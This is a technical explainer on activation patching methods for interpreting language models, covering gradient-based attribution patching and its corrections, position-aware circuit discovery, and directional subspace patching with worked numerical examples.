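The estimate for a layer's attention output is always the sum of the estimates for its heads, but real effects need not add up. For example, in a smooth version of the AND network, C = A × B, the slope of C with respect to each input is 1 in the clean run, where A and B are both 1. The estimated drop in C from disrupting either input alone is 1, which is correct, but the estimated drop from disrupting both is 2, when C actually falls by 1. In the corrupted run, where A and B are both 0, both slopes are 0, so the estimated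 effect of restoring both inputs is 0, although restoring them raises C to 1. Attribution patching therefore cannot replace experiments that patch several components together.

### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used to search for circuits, applies the same approximation to the connection from a sender u to a receiver v:

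score(u → v) = (u's donor output − u's recipient output) · (gradient of the measure at v's input)

The input to the receiver v is a sum of earlier outputs, so a given change to it has the same effect on the measure whichever sender it comes from. One gradient per receiver is therefore enough to score all its senders, and the method still needs only three passes. The score corresponds to the strict form of path patching, which holds fixed both the heads and the MLPs between sender and receiver. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sums each score over all token positions, whereas position-aware edge attribution patching keeps the positions separate.

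Syed and colleagues compared the scores with real patches in a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean that the method makes effects look twice as large as they are. But a correlation of 0.52 would give a slope of about 0.52 even if the estimates and the true effects had the same spread, so the slope mostly reflects scatter.

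Some estimates were clearly too high. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved one of these connections from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change. All the outliers they examined were connections that started at the token embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model because it matches no real token. Even so, the estimates recovered published circuits about as well as a search that used real patches.

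The estimate fails completely when the gradient is zero. This happens when the experimenter measures disrupting patches by the KL divergence between the model's unpatched and patched outputs. Before the patch, the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is 0, its minimum. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so every estimate is 0, however much damage the real patch would do. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference. Restoring patches do not have this problem, because the corrupted run already differs from the clean run that serves as the reference.

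### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for important sites that receive low estimates, since an experimenter who tests only the highest-ranked sites would miss them. They found two common causes of these underestimates and corrected both in a version they call AtP*.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in attribution patching. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and s is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The weight on "Mary" is then 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If s is 6 in the recipient run and −6 in the donor run, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002. But the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.03. Queries and keys are especially prone to this error because the softmax comes immediately after them. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, many of the sites that attribution patching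 missed were queries and keys whose patches changed attention substantially.

The correction computes the softmax exactly and uses the straight line only for what follows. For a query at position i, it combines the donor query with the recipient keys to get new attention weights A′, and then calculates

corrected estimate = Σ (A′(i, j) − A(i, j)) × ∂f/∂A(i, j), summed over positions j

A key affects the attention of every later position, so its estimate also sums over those positions. Changing one key changes only one score per query and leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so the new weights are quick to compute. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

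The other cause is that a site's effects along different routes can cancel. Suppose a neuron changes the measure by +10 directly and by −9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

The correction, known as GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. It adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by L − 1 rather than L, because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives an estimate of 0. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, and blocking any of the ten remaining layers gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron is no longer near the bottom of the list.

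For two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons, the neuron's direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times its total effect, as expected if its direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect effects.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the sites with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed fewer forward passes than patching sites one by one, in blocks or in random subsets, and the corrections generally improved it further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular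 pair.

### Averaging the slope between two runs

Integrated gradients is a more general remedy for misleading slopes. It uses the average slope along the straight path from r to d instead of the slope at r alone. In the multiplication example, the slopes at the midpoint (2.5, 4) are 4 and 2.5, which are also their averages along the path. The estimate becomes 1 × 4 + 2 × 2.5 = 9, which is the true effect. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average over the whole path always gives the exact effect for a single site.

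The drawback is that each site needs its own path. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by blending the two inputs instead. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), mixes the token vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences in m different proportions and averages the gradients from the m runs:

score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (1/m) Σ g(k), summed over k from 1 to m

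Here g(k) is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on a blend of k/m clean and 1 − k/m corrupted token vectors. With m = 5, the vector at the tenth token of the running example goes from 80% "Mary" and 20% "John" to pure "John". The blended runs differ from the clean run, so KL divergence can be used as the measure. The result is no longer exact, because blending the inputs does not move each activation along a straight line.

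Five EAP-IG steps were enough in GPT-2 small, and three worked about as well. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs. This worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks but did worse on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

On all six tasks, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, higher than that of plain edge attribution patching. But the typical size of the errors was about the same for both methods, and plain edge attribution patching ranked the full list of connections more accurately. EAP-IG was better at ranking roughly the 50 most important connections. On subject–verb agreement, for example, the plain method underrated the essential connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses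 EAP-IG to find the connections behind language models' inflated statements of confidence.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to the inputs responsible. In practice, these coefficients come from an ordinary backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants, so relevance patching (RelP), like attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

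One of RelP's rules concerns the nonlinear function in the MLP. GPT-2 uses GELU(x) = x Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, which replaces the slope of the tangent at x with the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at x. At x = −0.75, the tangent's slope is almost 0, so attribution patching predicts almost no effect for any donor value. RelP uses a slope of 0.23. If the donor value is 0, this gives the exact change in the function, 0.17. If the donor value is 2, RelP predicts a change of 0.62, far below the true change of 2.12.

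Another rule applies to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. A simplified version divides a vector by its length, and the rule treats that length as a constant when computing the gradient. Suppose the recipient vector is (1, 0) and the donor vector is (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the correct result after the patch is (0, 1). The ordinary gradient gives (1, 1), while the constant length gives the correct result. If the donor vector is instead (1.2, 0), the correct result is (1, 0). The ordinary gradient now gives exactly that, while the constant length gives (1.2, 0). Kramár and colleagues conclude from this geometry that the constant helps when a patch turns the vector a long way without changing its length much, as patches to the whole residual stream may do. It generally makes estimates for small patches less accurate.

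Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patches on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts in which the two names swapped roles. The table gives the correlations for five of the eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
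| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP matched real patching more closely than attribution patching did everywhere except on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. It improved most on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching's estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the true effects. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so estimates that were all twice the true effects would score 1.

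All these estimates require a donor run. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, and finds the directions these gradients share within each layer. It then ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. This removes the need to design a corrupted input, but the ranking does not estimate the effect of any particular patch.

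### When to trust the estimate

Attribution patching generally works best at fine grain. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it agreed well with real patches for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. One reason is that a single head contributes a small part of the residual stream, so patching it barely changes the scale that layer normalisation divides by, whereas a residual-stream patch replaces the whole vector. Coarse sites are also few enough to patch directly. Patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at 15 positions and 12 layers takes only 180 forward passes.

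Depth affects accuracy both within a model and between models. Nanda attributes the poor result for GPT-2 small's first MLP to its role as an extension of the token embeddings. Tokens are discrete, so a linear approximation between two of them is unlikely to capture how later layers respond. Deeper networks also pass each change through more nonlinear steps, but the number of layers alone does not predict accuracy. For attention outputs, plain attribution patching reached 0.94 in Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers, but only 0.40 in Qwen2-7B, which has 28.

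The direction of the patch may also affect accuracy. Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* for disrupting patches, found it noticeably less accurate for restoring patches on the John-and-Mary task, and could not explain why. For disrupting patches, they recommend AtP* on a single prompt pair. When averaging over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention sites and plain attribution patching for neurons.

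The usual safeguard is to test the highest-scoring sites with real patches. In the running example, checking the top 1,000 neuron sites takes about 1,004 forward passes in all, instead of 552,960. This exposes sites whose estimates are too high. Nanda points out that a backup head can have a steep slope even when its responses cancel out over the full patch, so a site with a high estimate and a small real effect may still be worth a closer look as a possible sign of redundancy.

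Testing the top of the list cannot reveal important sites further down, so Kramár and colleagues also repeatedly patch random subsets of all the sites. For each site outside the top of the list, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of subsets that do not. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the site's own effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the largest effect the search could have missed. Interactions between sites bias this comparison in proportion to the share of sites in each subset, which was 1% or 3% in their experiments.

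## Patching at a single token position

Gradient-based circuit searches usually sum a connection's scores over all the tokens in the prompt. The sum estimates the effect of patching the connection at every position at once. Patching at a single position measures the connection's effect at that position alone, which can be large even when the sum is close to zero.

### A place in the text and a moment in reading

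A single-position patch replaces a component's value at one token, such as head k's output z(k, i) at position i, while a patch of the whole head replaces its output at every position in the prompt. In the John-and-Mary sentence, the induction heads contribute at the second "John" and the name movers at the final "to". Patching an induction head only at "to" would therefore miss its contribution, and patching it at every position would capture the contribution without showing which position it came from.

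A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the results are the same as if the model had processed the tokens one by one. A patch at position i can therefore change that position and later ones, but not earlier ones. Patching successive positions can show when a piece of information becomes available, as well as where. In a model of a measured series, such as hourly temperatures, a position can be an actual timestep.

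*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses this order to study how a model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. It tests each head's necessity and sufficiency only at the position where the model makes its prediction. It patches each neuron at an earlier position twice, the second time holding fixed the value that a chosen head reads from that position. If the effect is smaller the second time, the neuron was acting through that head.

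### How a sum over positions can mislead

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that arise when a search adds up scores over positions. They illustrate each with three connections and two positions:

| Example | Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Largest size at one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
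| Cancellation | B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cancellation | C | −10 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Overestimation | D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Overestimation | E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Overestimation | F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Connection A has by far the strongest effect at either position, but its scores at the two positions cancel, so ranking by their sum puts it last in its group. Connection D has the largest single effect in its group, but E and F rank above it because they have moderate effects at both positions.

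The sums may be correct. If effects add up, patching A at both positions leaves the output unchanged, but it is a mistake to conclude that A plays no part in the computation. The second ranking is easier to defend, since E does have a larger total effect than D. D is the better choice only if the circuit can include a connection at one position and leave it out at another. D then contributes 2 with one entry, while E needs two entries to contribute 3.

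To find out how much this matters in practice, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. To measure the effect of cancellation, they compared two rankings based on edge attribution patching. The first summed the absolute scores over all positions and examples, so nothing could cancel. The second summed the signed scores over positions within each example, then summed the absolute values of those totals over examples. To measure overestimation, they compared the first ranking with one that used only the largest absolute score in each example. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three different subsets of the data. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked connections that differed between rankings.

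| Connections compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

If GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections without counting each position separately, the top 1% contains about 325. Cancellation would then replace about 56 of these, while a change of data would replace about 13. The ranking therefore depends on how the search treats positions, but these figures do not show which ranking gives the better circuit.

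Cancellation can also be modest. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, scored every connection at every position in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Adding up signed scores lost only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. This is consistent with the GPT-2 result, because a small loss in the total can still change which connections reach the top 1%. The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation, since 64% to 74% of the total absolute score fell at the position where the model makes its prediction.

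Some researchers add up scores across positions because a graph with a separate entry for every position is hard to read. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, does this for features, which are patterns it extracts from the activations. It keeps a map of where each feature is active, but the map alone doesn't show whether a feature helps the output at one position and hurts it at another.

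### Scoring a connection between two positions

Tracing a circuit through the sentence takes more than keeping the scores separate, because attention also moves information between positions. Ordinary edge attribution patching scores only connections between components at the same position. Haklay and colleagues introduced position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which adds the connections between positions.

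Consider a head that reads from position j while computing its output z(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j) at position i. The weights A(i, j) come from a softmax over the scores s(i, j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. PEAP scores three connections for each pair of positions. With an asterisk for donor values, the changes are:

- Value: replace v(j) with v\*(j) and keep the weights, so z\*(i) = z(i) + A(i, j) (v\*(j) − v(j)).
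- Key: replace s(i, j) with q(i)·k\*(j) / √d, recompute the softmax, and use the new weights to average the original values.
- Query: replace s(i, j) with q\*(i)·k(j) / √d, then proceed as for the key.

In each case, the estimated effect on the output measure f is

score = (z\*(i) − z(i)) · ∂f/∂z(i)

Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their scalar values are 4 and 0, so its output is 3. Patching in a donor value of 2 at the first position lowers the output to 1.5. If we instead patch in a donor key that makes the two attention scores equal, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls to 2. Patching in only a donor query that reverses the weights lowers the output to 1. Multiplying each change in output by a gradient of 0.5 gives scores of −0.75 for the value patch, −0.5 for the key patch and −1 for the query patch.

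Like AtP*, PEAP computes the softmax exactly, which avoids the error from saturated attention.

These patches are finer than ordinary query and key patches. Replacing a key normally changes how every later position attends to it, and replacing a query normally changes its scores with all the keys. Each PEAP patch changes the score between one query and one key. The effects of patching a query separately for each key need not add up to the effect of replacing the whole query. For example, if the donor query raises every attention score by the same amount, replacing the whole query has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But each separate patch raises one score relative to the rest and shifts the head's attention.

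Connections between positions matter most when a task requires the model to compare separate parts of a text. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses PEAP to study language models that grade text. These models may have to compare a premise with a hypothesis several words away. The paper measures a model's output as the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives each rating.

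### Circuit size and faithfulness

Separating positions makes the search much larger. On the John-and-Mary task, the graph averages about 593,000 connections in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start from the output at the last token. They repeatedly add whichever connection into the circuit has the highest absolute score. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, they remove any part with no path back to the token embeddings.

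They then tested how well each circuit reproduced the full model when they ablated every connection outside it. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's output measure divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of examples on which the circuit and the full model give the same top token. They used 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, on three tasks:

- Greater-than, in GPT-2 small. The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41. The corrupted prompt starts in 1701.
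- The John-and-Mary task, in both models. The corrupted prompts use three unrelated names.
- WinoBias, in Llama-3-8B. The model has to decide whether a pronoun refers to, say, a doctor or a nurse. The study used only prompts on which the model gave the wrong answer, in line with a gender stereotype.

In every combination of task and model, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored positions. On the greater-than task, the reduction was several orders of magnitude.

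Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison counts size. A circuit that ignores positions must include each connection at every position, so its size includes many copies that do nothing. The position-aware search can select the same circuit without those copies, so with perfect scores it could never do worse. The experiments show that approximate scores are accurate enough for the search to benefit from choosing connections separately at each position.

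A small circuit can still behave quite differently from the full model. On WinoBias, small circuits often gave the correct answer even though the full model had given the biased one on every prompt. The bias returned in larger circuits. This pattern was stronger in circuits that distinguished token positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, but they did not examine individual components to test this.

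### When sentences differ in length

A patch at position ten makes sense only if position ten plays the same role in both runs. If a name takes up two tokens in the corrupted sentence instead of one, every later word shifts one position later. The patch might then put a value computed at "gave" into the position of "a". *Beyond Patching* states the usual requirement that the corrupted prompt must keep the length and tokenization of the clean one. Otherwise, the difference between the two runs' activations mixes the intended change with incidental ones.

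Averaging over many examples also requires aligning token positions across those examples. The greater-than prompts all come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so the seventh token always has the same role. The John-and-Mary prompts come from 15 templates, so Wang and colleagues labelled five single-token roles by hand, including the two mentions of the repeated name and the last token. With these labels, an experimenter can average over "the second mention of the name" even when it is the tenth token in one sentence and the thirteenth in another.

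Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. Every token belongs to exactly one span, and the spans appear in the same order in every example. In the greater-than task, "war" could be the subject span in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another. The score for a connection from span S to span T is

score(S → T) = average over examples of Σ score(i → j), summed over tokens i in S and j in T

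The search builds a circuit from these span scores. To test it on a particular sentence, the experimenters expand each span connection back into all its token connections.

Requiring a fixed order is restrictive. The repeated name comes first in some John-and-Mary prompts, and the other name comes first in others. One schema can cover both groups only if it puts the two names in a single span, which mixes signals the circuit has to separate. Haklay and colleagues therefore searched for circuits separately in each group.

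Pooling tokens into spans also brings back some of the problems that PEAP was meant to solve. The formula adds signed scores within a span, so opposite effects on two tokens of the same name can still cancel. The circuit must also include a connection at every token of the span, even when only one matters. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that this is common, because language models tend to gather information about a name at its last token and about a sentence at its full stop.

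In the greater-than task, for example, the handwritten schema put the first two digits of the starting year in one span and the last two in another. A schema written by a language model put all four in one span, and its small circuits were less faithful. One likely reason is that the clean and corrupted prompts first differ at the last two digits. The activations at the first two digits are identical in both runs, so including connections there enlarges the circuit without improving it. At larger sizes, however, the circuits from the language model's schema were more faithful.

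Pooling can also hide how information moves within a span. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies how Gemma 2-2B learns from examples in the prompt, treats each example's input as one position and its output as another, even if they contain several tokens. It removes connections between these positions but keeps all connections within any position the circuit uses, so the experiment cannot show which connections within a position are necessary.

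Writing schemas by hand takes time and requires some knowledge of the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, write them and apply them to each prompt. They improved the results by marking the tokens to which the output was most sensitive, measured by multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from handwritten schemas. But in one run, only 48.1% of the John-and-Mary prompts were validly divided into spans, and the main results use the best of three runs for each method.

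### Addition, one digit at a time

Arithmetic shows the role of position clearly because each digit of the answer needs its own calculation. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to numbers of up to three digits. The input and output both start with the ones digit, so for 593 + 7 = 600 the input is 3, 9, 5 and the output is 0, 0, 6, 0. The last 0 is the overflow digit, which is 1 only if the answer reaches 1,000. With this order, each carry moves forwards through the text, in the direction that attention allows.

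The study compared four types of MLP: an ordinary MLP, a gated MLP that multiplied two sets of intermediate values together, a mixture of experts that sent each token to one of four smaller MLPs, and a mixture of gated experts.

Smithline and Mascioli paired inputs that required different operations at a chosen output digit, such as adding a carry in one and leaving the digit unchanged in the other. They then copied either the attention output or the MLP output from one input to the other, at that digit only. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted digit changed. They measured it for the tens, hundreds and overflow digits, typically with 200 to 400 pairs per digit, and averaged the rates over five training runs.

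In most cases, patching attention changed more predictions than patching the MLP. At the tens digit of the ordinary model, the flip rates were about 0.5 for attention and 0.1 for the MLP. At the hundreds digit, patching the MLP changed more predictions in three of the four model types, all except the plain mixture of experts.

An average over digits could hide this reversal. Suppose the flip rates for the tens, hundreds and overflow digits were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 for attention, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the MLP. The averages would be 0.4 and 0.2, which would make attention look more important for every digit. All but the tens-digit rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the ordinary model.

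The flip rate counts any change in the prediction, even if the new digit is not the donor's. Patching attention also changes the MLP's input at that position, so the flip rates for attention and the MLP do not add up to a single total. The overflow result is based on little variety, because only the seven inputs from 993 to 999 overflow, and every pair that differs in whether it overflows must include one of them.

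The same study contains a clearer case of a misleading average, from ablation rather than patching. When Smithline and Mascioli removed attention from the ordinary model, it still predicted 32.3% of the four output digits correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. A model could get the same score without adding by always writing 0 for the overflow digit, which is correct on 99.3% of inputs, and guessing the other three digits: (99.3 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 32.3%. The average therefore doesn't show that the MLP can do part of the addition alone.

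Averages are less misleading when the effect is similar at every digit. With the MLP removed instead, the mixture-of-experts model averaged 44.3% accuracy, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy at individual digits ranged from 38% to 56%, while the ordinary model's stayed near 10%. Both the averages and the per-digit results support the conclusion that attention contributes more to accuracy in the mixture-of-experts model.

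## Patching a direction inside an activation

Even a patch of one head at one token can transfer more than one piece of information. The S-inhibition heads, for example, carry both the position of the repeated name and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two with specially written donor sentences, but these are not always available.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that researchers have known since the 1980s that one neuron often plays several roles, and that a network can represent a variable as a pattern across many neurons. Replacing one neuron may therefore change several variables slightly without fully replacing any. A subspace patch instead replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions.

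### A subspace patch in two dimensions

Let r be the recipient activation, d the donor activation and v a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

r′ = r + ((d − r) · v) v

The dot product gives the distance between donor and recipient along v, and the patch moves the recipient that far along v. To patch a subspace with several perpendicular directions, the experimenter adds one such term for each direction. If the directions span the whole activation, r′ equals d and the result is an ordinary patch. If v points along one neuron's axis, the result is a neuron patch. The formula also applies to a single recurrent pass or denoising step.

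Suppose two neurons store two variables, position along (0.6, 0.8) and name along (0.8, −0.6). The recipient activation r is (3, 4) and the donor activation d is (1, −7), so d − r is (−2, −11). Its dot product with the position direction is −10. The patch therefore adds −10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−6, −8) to r, and the patched activation is (−3, −4).

| Activation | Neuron values | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
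| Recipient | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Donor | (1, −7) | −5 | 5 |
| Recipient with neuron 1 patched | (1, 4) | 3.8 | −1.6 |
| Recipient with the position direction patched | (−3, −4) | −5 | 0 |

The directional patch sets position to its donor value and leaves the name unchanged. The neuron patch changes both variables and moves the name away from its donor value. The directional patch can change position without affecting the name only because the two directions are perpendicular. A network that stores more variables than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions perpendicular, so a patch along one direction will also change other variables.

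### Choosing the direction

The simplest choice of direction is the difference of class means. The experimenter averages the activations over each of two groups of inputs, such as sentences with the repeated name first and sentences with it second, then subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. This method doesn't use the model's output, and the direction includes anything else that differs on average between the two groups.

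Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from the effect of the patch. It rotates the donor and recipient activations, swaps a chosen number of coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the patched output matches what a hypothesis about the model's algorithm predicts. If only one coordinate is swapped, DAS learns a single direction v.

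In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. They optimized for a high logit difference when the donor and recipient sentences had the two names in the same order, and for a low one when the order differed, because a reversed position signal should make the model predict the repeated name.

A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made set of directions. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. If D(j) is the vector of feature j, and s(j) is its strength in the recipient and s\*(j) its strength in the donor, a feature patch is

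r′ = r + (s\*(j) − s(j)) D(j)

Adding only the change preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The encoder sets the strengths, so the patch may move the activation a different distance than a projection onto D(j) would.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not contain the variable the experimenter wants to patch. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained these autoencoders on representations of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They measured how often a feature for a word in a given grammatical role was more active when the word filled that role than when it did not. Across six models, the score ranged from 73% to 98% when the autoencoders received no labels, and from 97% to nearly 100% when training tied each feature to a known word and role.

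### One direction against the full residual stream

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, compared a one-direction patch with a full patch at every layer of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They studied how models represent time horizon, which is how far into the future a situation extends. Their explicit prompts add a time phrase, such as "this afternoon" or "in five years", to a fixed sentence, for example one about saving money. The implicit prompts name only an activity, such as covering seasonal utility costs or developing an estate plan.

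The full patch copied the residual stream at one layer from a long-horizon run into a short-horizon run. The directional patch copied only its component along the difference of class means at that layer. Gupta and Shenk divided the effect of the directional patch by the effect of the full patch. The table gives the rank correlation between depth and a version of this ratio based on cosine similarity. A value of −1 means that the ratio fell from each layer tested to the next.

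| Model | Explicit prompts | Implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.35 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.83 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 2-2B | −0.86 | −0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.08 | +0.19 |
| Pythia-12B | −0.99 | −1.00 |

The ratio of the direction's effect to the full patch's effect fell clearly toward the output in only two models, so the fall is not a general property of language models. The ratio can fall even while the direction's effect grows, if the full patch's effect grows faster. The full patch's effect grew with depth in every model, and the direction's absolute effect also kept rising with depth in all four Qwen models.

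Gupta and Shenk attribute this growth to late patches having fewer layers left to dilute them. The effect probably also grows because information from earlier tokens accumulates at the patched position. Patching every position would reproduce the donor's output at whichever layer it was done, so the effect could not grow with depth.

The ratio also doesn't show what the rest of the full patch carries. Gupta and Shenk attribute the remainder to differences in wording, position and length, which the directional patch leaves out. But it could also include information about time horizon in directions that the class means miss. Full patches between prompts with the same horizon but different wording would help separate these explanations.

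In Llama-3.1-8B, the directional patch had almost no effect at any layer. It changed the output by a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ in the other models, while the full patch had an ordinary effect. Gupta and Shenk could not tell whether Llama represents time horizon along a different direction or the run contained a scaling error, and they exclude Llama from their argument about the ratio.

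### Waking a dormant pathway

A directional patch with a large effect can mislead as well. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can change the output as intended through a route that the model does not normally use. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

- u is disconnected. It differs between donor and recipient, but later computation ignores it.
- w is dormant. Later computation would respond to a change along it, but it has the same value in donor and recipient.

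Patching u alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching w alone has no effect because there is no difference to transfer. Now let v = (u + w)/√2. Donor and recipient differ along v, because they differ along u. The patch therefore adds

½ ((d − r) · u) (u + w)

Only the w part affects later computation; the u part does not. The patch has turned a difference that had no downstream effect into a change that alters what the model computes.

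Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It computes three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), from an input x and outputs 2h2 + h3. Here h1 is disconnected and h2 is dormant. The table shows the effect of patching when the donor's input is 5 and the recipient's is 1.

| Patched direction | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
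| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the donor's answer without touching h3, the only hidden value that normally carries the input to the output.

Transformer MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a position direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution.

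The patches swapped values between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. In the table, a 100% reduction in the logit difference means that the right name's logit was no higher than the wrong name's on average, and a 200% reduction would fully reverse the difference.

| Patch in layer 8 at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
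|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of the effect. This removal should have made little difference if the direction were the model's own position signal. Patching all the neurons even helped the model slightly. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. They accept the residual-stream direction as genuine, partly because it lies where earlier circuit analysis had located the signal.

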